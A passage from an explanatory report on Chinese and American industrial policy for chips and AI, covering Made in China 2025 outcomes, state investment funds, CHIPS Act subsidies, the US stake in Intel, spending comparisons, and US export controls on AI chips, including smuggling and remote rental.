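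*Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff report for a commission that advises the US Congress, compares the targets of the Chinese plan of the same name with the results. China broadly met its targets in about half of the sectors, including electric vehicles, ships, electrical equipment and space equipment. The plan did not necessarily cause these results, since earlier state support had already put China on course to dominate ships and electrical equipment by the time the plan began in 2015. Some targets were wildly optimistic, so missing them doesn't prove that the plan failed.

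Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025), of the research firm Rhodium Group, looked instead at whether Chinese companies could compete with foreign ones. In *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, they found large gains in electric vehicles, communications equipment, drones, ships and high-speed rail. But China still depended heavily on foreign companies for cutting-edge chips, commercial aircraft, high-end machine tools and biomedical drugs.

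Blaugher and colleagues count medicine among the successes because China met most of its targets for biopharmaceuticals and medical devices. The two reports disagree more about what counts as success than about the facts. The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members compete with Chinese firms, commissioned the Rhodium report, but its findings are not favorable to those members. In its survey, 62% of foreign firms expected their Chinese competitors to catch up within five to ten years.

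The two reports largely agree on why some Chinese industries did better than others. Chinese firms advanced most where production needed a lot of capital, where the home market was large (often with state help), or where the industry was new and had no established world leader. They did worst against a few strong incumbents that closely guarded their specialised technology.

Chips show how much the last condition matters. China aimed to supply half of its own chips by 2020 but reached only 16.6%, even though state-led investment exceeded $150 billion by 2024, about three times the American support for chip production under the CHIPS and Science Act. The money did help with older types of chip, for which equipment was easier to get. China's share of world capacity for these chips rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023.

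Chipmakers' costs fall quickly as they gain experience, which at first sight makes chipmaking an ideal industry to subsidise. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) use confidential industry data from 2004 to 2019 to work out what each type of chip cost to make and how that cost changed with experience. They estimate a learning rate of around 22%, more than double the estimate for batteries. Factories learned from their own production and from factories in other countries, and the estimated effect of experience is much smaller when the economists leave out this cross-border learning.

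The data don't show how the knowledge travels, but the economists suggest several routes. A company that designs chips may order them from manufacturers in different countries and carry lessons from one to another. Equipment suppliers and engineers who change jobs probably do the same. Knowledge also spreads through foreign investment, joint research and technology licences, all of which require someone to agree to share it. One country's subsidies can therefore help producers abroad, but companies can also cut a country off from this knowledge.

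Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They consider technology transfer as important to the industry's development as state support. China used policies similar to those of other Asian economies, but American allies had better access to foreign technology. The amount of state support does not seem to have been the problem. The economists estimate that China's support was comparable to other countries' relative to market size, though they warn that Chinese subsidies are particularly hard to measure and that one of their main databases misses much of the local support.

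### Market size, engineers and other explanations

In talks with the IMF, Chinese officials attributed the country's success to economies of scale, integrated supply chains and a large, well-educated workforce, and gave industrial policy and the exchange rate only a "secondary role". This is partly right, but a big market and plentiful engineers help every Chinese industry, so they can't by themselves explain why batteries succeeded and airliners have struggled, or why the solar industry grew faster in cities that paid subsidies than in similar cities that did not. They may well explain why subsidies worked in China that would have failed in a smaller country.

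These advantages also depend partly on policy. The state created much of the early home market for electric cars, and it pays for part of the research and training that produces skilled engineers. China's share of world research spending rose from 4% in 2000 to 26% in 2023. DiPippo and colleagues think policy has been better at expanding such inputs than at getting them to the most productive firms.

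The exchange rate has recently given Chinese exporters a substantial advantage. China's currency lost about 13% of its inflation-adjusted value against those of its trading partners between 2022 and 2025, mostly because prices rose more slowly in China than abroad. The IMF considers the currency undervalued by 12% to 21%. But a weak currency makes all exports cheaper, so de Soyres and colleagues doubt it explains why the sectors with the most state support did best. The recent fall also came too late to explain China's lead in solar cells, which it already had in 2011. The fall more likely increased the sales of industries that were already strong.

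Entrepreneurs deserve much of the credit too. *How Solar Developed from the Bottom-Up in China* (Nahm, 2023) describes how solar firms were already exporting before Beijing first intervened in the industry in 2009. Xing, Liu and Zhang argue that the electric car industry needed both state support and competition. Subsidies and charging stations brought in customers, and competition among many carmakers drove down costs. Beijing mostly leaves fast-moving industries such as these to private companies, while state-owned firms dominate heavy industry and raw materials.

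The role of foreign companies is the hardest of these explanations to separate from policy, because the companies came for the market and the state set the terms. According to Boullenois and colleagues, China reduced its dependence on imports largely by pressing foreign firms to make advanced goods in the country. Chinese companies also bought foreign firms for their technology. Both methods fail when a foreign company keeps its best technology at home. Access to foreign knowledge best fits the pattern of successes and failures, because it varies much more between Chinese industries than the other explanations do: the supply of engineers, market size and the currency.

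### Which kinds of support worked

DiPippo and colleagues conclude that policy contributed meaningfully but unevenly to China's technological rise. It mainly helped industries grow faster once their technology was commercially viable, by financing factories and bringing suppliers together. The studies of solar panels and batteries support that view. They suggest that without subsidies these industries would have been smaller and their products more expensive, but they don't show that China would have had no solar or battery industry.

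Subsidies for buyers have a mixed record, seemingly because the money does not always go to domestic producers. In the solar study, paying people to install panels did less for a city's own industry than paying firms to make or improve them. A city that subsidises installation may be buying panels from another city, much as Germany's subsidies paid for Chinese factories. China's subsidies for electric cars worked better as industrial policy because most of the cars and batteries were made in China. Keeping out foreign suppliers helped to ensure this, but it is risky because it raises prices for buyers from the start and is worthwhile only if domestic firms still have a lot to learn and learn it quickly.

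Paying firms to enter an industry has the worst record, at least in shipbuilding, and subsidies that keep weak firms alive are little better. But DiPippo and colleagues argue that the duplicate factories and price wars that Beijing now condemns also produced the speed and low costs that made Chinese firms competitive. If so, a more disciplined policy directed from Beijing could save money but produce fewer successful companies.

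The choice of industry matters at least as much as the type of subsidy. Support has worked best in growing industries where costs fall with experience and where firms can buy or learn the technology they lack. Where the leading firms will not share their technology, as in advanced chips, Chinese support has expanded production of older technology much faster than it has narrowed the gap with the leaders.

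## What do the two governments do to build their AI industries?

China supports its AI industry mainly through state investment funds, subsidised computing power and purchases by public bodies. The United States gives grants and tax credits for chip factories, taxes some imports and tries to speed up construction. In both countries, private companies do most of the frontier work and pay for most of the data centres.

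### China's plans and targets

Beijing sets out its priorities in five-year plans. Boullenois and colleagues found that the 2016–2020 plan mentions AI four times, the 2021–2025 plan six times and the 2026–2030 plan 52 times. Local governments issued two policies with AI in the title in 2016 and 584 in 2025. The wording of national plans matters because investors use it to decide what to fund, as Wang explains in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

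China's 2026–2030 plan calls for "extraordinary measures" on key technologies, including chips. In testimony to Congress, Chan (2026) described these measures as an attempt to break through American export controls. According to DiPippo and colleagues, the plan also gives priority to ten new industries and aims to curb subsidy races between provinces. The plan's funding depends on annual budgets. The 2026 budget provides nearly 1.3 trillion yuan (about $190 billion) for all science and technology, an increase of 7.1%. Total government spending grew by about 1% a year in 2024 and 2025.

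In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the "AI+" initiative to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. Its main targets are a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications. By 2035 China is supposed to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society. The policy does not make clear what counts as penetration. If owning a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could meet the targets with little effect on productivity.

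Analysts disagree about how far AI+ is also a plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research group, argues that the policy made AGI-linked goals part of China's modernisation plans, and that Beijing wants frontier breakthroughs as well as wide use. Chan's view is that AGI is not Beijing's goal. The numerical targets support this view because they concern use, though a government can pursue a goal without publishing a number for it.

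A separate plan for manufacturing, issued in January 2026, has more concrete targets. Chinese industry is to use three to five general-purpose large models in factories and create 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 industrial datasets and 500 "application scenarios". A scenario is a trial use of a technology that does not yet have enough customers. State-owned companies, local governments and public institutions find or create these uses, much as cities once favoured electric cars when issuing number plates. Officials can easily count scenarios, but a demonstration project may not lower a factory's costs much.

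### The chip fund and the guidance funds

China's best-known state investor is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which the finance ministry and a state bank set up in 2014. It buys shares in chip companies rather than giving them grants. Its first phase raised 138.7 billion yuan and backed SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker NAURA, among others. A second phase of 204 billion yuan followed in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. The three phases total almost $100 billion.

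In January 2025 two ministries created a National AI Industry Investment Fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) for young companies. Part of the money came from the third phase of the Big Fund, so adding the two funds together counts some of it twice. Less than a year later Beijing launched a national venture fund with 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion). This fund is often described as worth $138 billion, but that figure is roughly the 1 trillion yuan the government hopes to attract from regional and private investors over the fund's lifetime.

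Most of China's state venture money passes through government guidance funds, which combine public and private capital to invest in priority industries. By the end of 2024, investors had committed 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) to these funds but had not paid in all of it. According to Wang, nearly a quarter of what the funds invested between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms. Singer and Sheehan point out that government venture funds also invest in inland regions where private investors are scarce.

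State money made up 81% of the capital in Chinese venture and private equity funds in 2025, up from 65% in 2019. Boullenois and colleagues say that public capital partly crowded out private investors. Wang emphasises other causes, including American restrictions on investment in China and Beijing's crackdown on technology companies in 2021. Deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of the Chinese total by value in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. Both explanations are probably right, since the state helped to cause the shortage of private capital that its own money then made up for.

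The funds are supposed to invest over 15 to 20 years, but the money passes through several investors, each wanting results sooner than the last. The 2025 venture fund, for instance, invests in regional funds, which invest in smaller funds that private investors usually manage. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they move. They often require companies to invest in the local economy in return for funding. Private investors protect themselves with redemption clauses, which oblige a company to buy back their shares, with interest, if it misses a deadline or target. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals have such a clause, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable.

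Start-ups that have only a few years to show a return have good reason to copy whatever is already attracting money. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, about 40% of the world's total. Later, more than 150 manufacturers entered the market for humanoid robots within two years. Beijing has responded with new rules that score guidance funds on how well they follow national priorities, discourage duplicate local funds and allow more early losses. DiPippo and colleagues doubt that closer supervision will be enough, because short horizons and political interference are built into the system.

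### Cheap computing and idle data centres

China also subsidises the use of computing power. Some cities have given start-ups vouchers worth between $140,000 and $280,000 to help pay for training large models, according to Sumability's *China Subsidizes AI Startups with Computing Vouchers to Counter US Export Curbs*. The vouchers make computing cheaper for these start-ups but don't add chips, so they can only partly make up for a shortage.

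Other vouchers help small firms use existing models. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) explains that these cover the cost of a licence or online access. Firms may spend them only on models registered with China's internet regulator. The leading American developers do not offer their models in China, so the subsidy goes to Chinese developers.

The Chinese government is building a national computing network to connect data centres and use renewable electricity in the western provinces. Chan (2025) writes in *China's AI industrial policy* that the network has suffered from poorly built data centres. Companies and local governments proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the west. Many of the centres built since 2023 have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects.

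Wang replies that overcapacity is bad for investors but helps spread the technology. Competition among Chinese developers cut the price of using their models by more than 90%. In the first half of 2025, China's public clouds processed 536.7 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), nearly five times as many as in all of 2024. The electric car industry went through a similar shakeout, and the survivors became strong exporters.

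This is a better defence of having too many model developers than of having too many data centres. Rival developers push down prices, but a badly built data centre in the wrong place may attract no customers at any price. China is also short of good AI chips, and leading developers cannot use the ones in half-empty local data centres. *China's evolving industrial policy for AI*, an introduction by Chan, Smith and colleagues to RAND's June 2025 study *Full Stack*, also cites the inefficient allocation of chips as an example of waste.

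### Public customers, domestic chips and researchers

Government bodies and state-owned companies are early customers for Chinese AI. In the first half of 2024 they issued hundreds of tenders for projects involving large models, worth more than 1.3 billion yuan in total. That was over twice as much as in all of 2023 but less than $200 million, too little to support even one leading developer. The orders probably matter more as a signal to other buyers than as revenue. Since January 2026 new guidelines have formally favoured domestic products in public procurement, including software and digital infrastructure.

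Beijing also presses private companies to buy Chinese chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is spending a larger share of its budget on domestic AI chips, partly to reduce political risk and partly because Beijing has called for it, as Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. Chinese chips had 41% of the domestic market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had 90% or more before 2023. It is hard to say how much of this change Chinese policy caused, because American export controls were restricting what Nvidia could sell over the same period.

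China's support for research and talent is less visible but may last longer. Provinces offer their own incentives to attract AI specialists. Local governments have also founded laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Lab, that do basic research, help write industry standards and train researchers. A national pilot scheme begun in 2025 matches technologies from state-funded research with companies that can produce them at scale. The first 67 were mostly sensors, materials, industrial software and manufacturing equipment, which suggests that Beijing sees moving technology from the laboratory to the factory as a weak point.

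### Private companies and golden shares

Chan and colleagues conclude that private companies have produced most of China's progress in AI and that state support has made them more competitive. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance are all private. Beijing deliberately leaves AI development to such companies, as it did with electric cars.

The Chinese government keeps some control over these companies through "golden shares", small state holdings that carry unusual influence. In 2021, a state-backed company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. A stake of that size provides almost no capital. Singer and Sheehan count the acquisition of board seats as part of the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, along with fines and antitrust investigations. Golden shares are therefore better understood as a tool of political control than as support for the industry,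 and the threat of interference may have discouraged some private investment.

### American chip factories and the stake in Intel

American support has concentrated on chip factories. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, including $39 billion to encourage manufacturing. The Act also created a tax credit worth 25% of a company's investment in a chip factory, and Congress raised the credit to 35% in July 2025.

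The Act's clearest result is in Arizona. TSMC, which received a $6.6 billion grant, began mass production at its first factory there in late 2024. In October 2025, Nvidia presented the first American-made wafer for its Blackwell AI chips. At that point the chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. Other projects have moved more slowly. Intel, for example, has postponed opening its new Ohio factory to 2030 or later.

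It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the Act. TSMC announced its Arizona plans in 2020, two years before the Act passed, although the company expected subsidies. In March 2025 it raised its planned investment from $65 billion to $165 billion without a new grant, while President Trump was threatening to tax imported chips.

In August 2025 the US government went further and paid $8.9 billion for a stake of about 10% in Intel, the only American company trying to make the most advanced processors for other firms. The shares cost $20.47 each, when the market price was nearly $25. Little of the money was new, since about $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received. The rest came from a programme to make secure chips for the military.

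Critics of the deal object that the government now owns part of a company that it regulates and buys from, and that competes with other American chipmakers. Officials could favour Intel in contracts or press potential customers to place orders. Intel warned investors that the stake might hurt its sales abroad, which bring in about three-quarters of its revenue. The administration replied that taxpayers should get something in return for their money. There is also a security argument for keeping one American company at the frontier of chipmaking, since TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan.

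The security argument justifies helping Intel, but it does not explain why shares are better than grants. The grants required Intel to reach construction milestones, and the new agreement dropped that requirement. The government gained a share of any profits but gave up some of its power to make Intel build factories. It also agreed to take no board seat and, with limited exceptions, to vote with Intel's board. Its 10% stake gives it less formal say in Intel than China has in ByteDance's subsidiary with 1%. But a president can influence a company without a board seat, by imposing tariffs or awarding contracts.

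### Chip tariffs and investment pledges

The Trump administration has also used tariffs to bring factories to the United States. In August 2025 Trump said he would put a 100% tariff on imported chips but exempt companies that were building in the country. In January 2026 he introduced a much narrower tariff of 25% on certain advanced AI chips, which exempted those imported for American data centres. He left open the possibility of a broader tariff later.

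The same month, Taiwan agreed that its companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States and that its government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. In return, Taiwanese firms that build American chip factories may import chips without paying the tariff, up to a limit that rises with the capacity they build.

The threat of a tariff seems to have achieved more than the tariff itself. A broad tax on chips would raise the cost of the data centres that the government wants companies to build, which is presumably why the first tariff exempted data-centre chips. But investment pledges are a poor measure of success, because they cover many years, often include projects that companies had already planned, and are hard to enforce. Companies may also wait to see whether the next president keeps the tariffs before spending the money.

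### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan with more than 90 proposed measures to speed up innovation, build more infrastructure and promote American leadership abroad. Most direct federal agencies to remove rules, share data, set standards or buy AI, and need little new money. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, directing the Department of Energy to build a shared AI platform for science using the national laboratories' data and supercomputers.

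On the day the plan was released, Trump signed orders on construction and exports. The construction order speeds up federal permits for large data centres and the power plants and transmission lines that serve them. It covers, among others, projects that need more than 100 megawatts of electricity. It also opens federal land to developers. The Department of Energy had already chosen four of its own sites for data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Federal permits are only one cause of delay, because states and local utilities control much of the process for connecting data centres to the grid.

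The second order set up a programme to export complete American AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security and applications. The government supports the packages it selects with diplomacy and with loans or guarantees from its export credit and development agencies. The aim is for other countries to build on American technology before they commit to Chinese systems. The programme may help most in poorer countries, where buyers need finance and Chinese companies already compete on price. As with Intel, though, officials have to choose between companies, and large firms can assemble a full package more easily than small ones.

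These measures fit Jernite and colleagues' description of an American strategy in which the state and private companies depend on each other. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that the private sector's successes still left "glaring gaps" that needed government support.

### Comparing the money

Public spending on AI is hard to compare because neither government reports it in full. A Federal Reserve analysis cited in Meta-Guide's *China's Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition* provides one starting point. Chinese local government venture funds put about $184 billion into nearly ten thousand AI-related firms over a decade, an average of $18 billion a year. China's Big Fund has raised new money every five years, so spreading its third phase over that period adds perhaps $10 billion a year. The US CHIPS Act comes to about $11 billion a year if it is also spread over five years. Unclassified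 federal research on AI cost another $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025.

Private spending is much larger. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the year (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). In the same quarter, Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, spent 81.4 billion yuan and Alibaba spent 50.5 billion (金融界 2026, *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI*). Together, that is about $20 billion at the exchange rate in Alibaba's results. ByteDance, a private company, does not publish such figures, but it was discussing capital spending of up to $70 billion for 2026, more than twice its 2025 total, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 丁 (2026), *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*.

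The table converts these figures into rough yearly amounts. For Tencent and Alibaba it multiplies the third quarter by four.

| Spending | Rough amount per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state venture money for AI-related firms | $18 billion | Meta-Guide |
| Big Fund, third phase | $10 billion | Wang |
| CHIPS Act | $11 billion | Wang |
| US federal AI research, unclassified | $3 billion | Meta-Guide |
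| Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance | up to $150 billion | 金融界; 丁 |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald |

By this count, China's government spends about twice as much as the American one ($28 billion against $14 billion), while American companies spend about five times as much as Chinese ones. The real gap between the companies is probably wider, because Tencent's quarter was exceptional, with capital spending more than six times that of a year earlier, and ByteDance's figure is the top of a range under discussion. But not all of the American total is for AI. About a third of Amazon's spending went outside its cloud division. Both lists also leave out large investors, such as Oracle in the United States and Huawei and the state-owned telecoms companies in China.

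Figures for public spending are less reliable than those for private spending. The Chinese figures omit cheap land, tax breaks, local computing subsidies and cheap credit. The central bank's quota for low-cost loans to technology firms rose from 200 billion yuan in 2022 to 1.2 trillion (about $180 billion) in early 2026, though only the discount on the interest rate is a subsidy. The American figures omit tax relief. Since 2025 American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new servers from their taxable profits in the first year, which postpones a great deal of tax when they buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

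These omissions are too small to reverse the overall result. If China's public spending were double the estimate, its total public and private spending would still be a little over $200 billion a year, compared with almost $750 billion in the United States. In about three weeks, the four American companies spend as much as the third phase of the Big Fund. Even in China, Tencent spent more in one quarter than the national AI fund's entire capital.

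### When private capital outweighs the state's

The American build-out depends on investors' and lenders' confidence. In the year to September 2026 the four companies together had $62 billion left after capital spending, 70% less than a year earlier. In the third quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than their businesses brought in. If share prices fell sharply, the companies might cut their spending within months, and Washington has no programme large enough to replace it. The big technology companies also make up so much of the American stock market that a fall in their shares would hurt the wider economy.

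Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has responded to such worries by saying "We can fund this plan." The company expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Amazon has an interest in reassuring its shareholders, but the four companies are still very profitable and can borrow. Some of the spending would also be hard to stop quickly. Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, which gives its suppliers some security but exposes Google to heavy losses if demand is lower than expected. Investors at least have a reason to abandon bad projects, whereas a local government may keep an idle data centre open to avoid embarrassment.

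Chinese technology companies face the same pressure. Alibaba's profit fell by 75% in the second quarter of 2026 as it spent more on AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026). In the following quarter, its capital spending and other costs exceeded the cash its business generated by 34.5 billion yuan. ByteDance's profit for the first half of the year fell to $20 billion, although its revenue rose by around 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

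The largest Chinese companies can still raise money. ByteDance sought a $20 billion loan and increased it to $29.6 billion because banks offered so much, though the parties had not yet signed in early September. Two American banks, Citigroup and JPMorgan, were coordinating the loan. Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI. Start-ups have much less access to capital, but the biggest firms are limited more by what they can buy than by how much they can raise.

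Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that changing rules on computing power around the world might lead the company to lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and its overall investment (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Alibaba had spent more than 118 billion yuan in two quarters, almost a third of the 380 billion it had originally planned for three years. It still expects its heaviest investment in 2027 and the first half of 2028, when its own chip division should be able to supply more chips.

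More state funding for AI companies would therefore do little for Alibaba or ByteDance. Beijing can help them more by paying for things they cannot easily buy or build themselves. RAND identifies three: domestic chips and their supply chain, electricity for data centres, and skilled people. American cloud companies can already buy the best chips, so they most need Washington to speed up permission to build and connect their data centres.

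## How do American export controls work, and how much computing power do they deny China?

The rules that worry Alibaba's chief executive come mainly from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department. BIS decides which products, buyers and uses need a licence and how readily to grant one, rather than banning exports to China outright. For the best AI chips it has usually applied a "presumption of denial", under which it refuses nearly every application. By changing that policy, BIS can allow or block trade worth billions of dollars without revising the list of controlled products.

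### What the controls cover

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates its H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The H100 does half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Since October 2023 an AI chip has needed a licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Chips below that limit can also need one if they have high performance for their size, because a buyer could otherwise get around the limit by joining several small chips together.

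The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to chips made in Taiwan, which ordinary export rules don't cover. It applies to a foreign-made item if the manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose main equipment depends on them. All the leading foundries use American tools, so TSMC needs the US government's permission to make a powerful AI chip for a Chinese customer.

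BIS also restricts what China needs to make its own chips. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and tightened those on chipmaking equipment. If the Netherlands and Japan did not also restrict this equipment, Chinese factories could replace some American machines with Dutch or Japanese ones. Equipment controls work slowly because they limit the chips China can make in future years rather than the ones it can buy today.

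Some controls depend on the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for goods that others can buy without one, and it added Huawei in 2019. A company headquartered in China also needs a licence to buy advanced chips for a data centre in another country, but until November 2026 it could usually rent the same chips from a company based elsewhere.

### From the first rule to the H200

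On 7 October 2022 BIS introduced the first broad controls on AI chips, covering those that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on two products and sold them in China as the A800 and H800, with their processing power almost intact. A year later BIS dropped the test of connection speed, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, just under a limit of 2,400 for chips of its type. The H20 calculates slowly, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models.

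In January 2025 the Biden administration issued two more rules within days of each other. One dealt with foundries, after TSMC had made silicon that ended up in Huawei's AI chips. BIS told foundries to presume that an advanced processor was a controlled data-centre chip unless they had specific reasons to think otherwise, such as government approval of the company that designed it.

The AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), divided the world into tiers, with few limits for close allies, caps for most other countries and a near-ban for China. It also introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. That month the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, which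 technology companies and allied governments had opposed. The formal repeal took another 18 months, and in the meantime companies were unsure which parts still applied.

Policy on the H20 changed even faster. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when the Commerce Department began to require a licence to export the chip. Washington lifted the restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

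In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. Under the terms BIS set out in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, it now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS seems to have drawn the limit around existing products, since AMD's MI325X, which it names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900.

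Under these conditions, a company's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its shipments of that chip to American users, and they may not delay American orders. The Chinese buyer must screen remote users of the chips. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States, which also makes chips made in Taiwan subject to the 25% import tariff. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies buying the same chips for data centres abroad.

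Critics of the decision expected it to greatly increase China's computing power. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that sales at the full cap would raise China's processing power more than 250% above its expected level for 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that three million H200s would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced by chipmakers in 2026 as China would. With unrestricted H200 sales, it would get only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much.

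Actual sales have been far smaller. IFP reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s by early March, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing to approve imports. Nvidia's chief executive said later that month that production would restart. But *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 had reached mainland China by November, little more than 1% of the Council on Foreign Relations' estimate of three million. The critics may have been right about how many chips the new policy permitted, but they overestimated how many Beijing would let its companies buy, and Beijing's restrictions now account for some of China's shortage of Nvidia chips.

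### Smuggled chips

Chinese companies have obtained many more restricted chips through smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The 90% confidence range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached the estimate in two ways. The first method adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing or been diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for allegations that may be wrong and for undetected smuggling. Epoch's central assumption is that the authorities and the press find about a quarter of smuggled chips, within a range of 10% to 80%. This method gives about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China, where reporters have found dozens, by the volume each might sell, and gives about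 700,000. The rough agreement is encouraging, though both estimates rely on some of the same news reports.

In the largest criminal case, US prosecutors accuse several employees of the American server manufacturer Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. In the indictment, they trace $510 million worth of servers to China in April and May 2025, when Washington had blocked the H20. Grunewald reports that Bloomberg has identified the front company as OBON, a Bangkok firm. He points out that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Thailand, which has only a few hundred.

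Trade statistics are further evidence of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs figures rarely match exactly, and they include ordinary servers that need no licence. But Nanos and colleagues calculate that the servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary ones. They estimate that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, which is equivalent to over a million H100s if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. That is towards the top of Epoch AI's range, but it also covers most of an additional year.

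American officials can do little about the chips once they are in China, where selling them is legal. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents indicating that Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers inside the country. The servers' owner, a drone distributor, bought the servers from a company owned by an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot AI disputes this account.

One proposed remedy is to make chips report their location. In the simplest version, a chip answers a signal from a server at a known location, and the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) says American policymakers increasingly favour the idea. Location checks could reveal that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia has left the country, but not who is using a chip that has stayed there.

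### Renting abroad

Renting chips abroad was legal because BIS did not count providing computing power over a network as exporting the hardware. The agency gave this advice in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on thousands of Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia as long as a non-Chinese company owned them.

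Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, shows how hard it can be to tell renting from smuggling. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, and it rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Alibaba reportedly lent the company money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of the chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies any smuggling.

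The US government was slow to act against Megaspeed. The Commerce Department reportedly paused its investigation of the company after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and the Justice Department later took over the case. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a proposal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List stalled for months, even though the Treasury secretary and others pressed for it. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the list on 23 November 2026.

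By then the US government was already reconsidering whether to let Chinese firms rent chips abroad. BIS began to map Chinese firms' use of Nvidia chips abroad after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in the summer (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). In early November Nvidia imposed its own limit, a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers at its overseas cloud partners (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). The black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips rose to $2.8 million.

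### The rule of November 2026

On 15 November BIS (2026) announced a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written, an unusual arrangement for an export control. The rule took effect four days later as an interim final rule, so it is already binding, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

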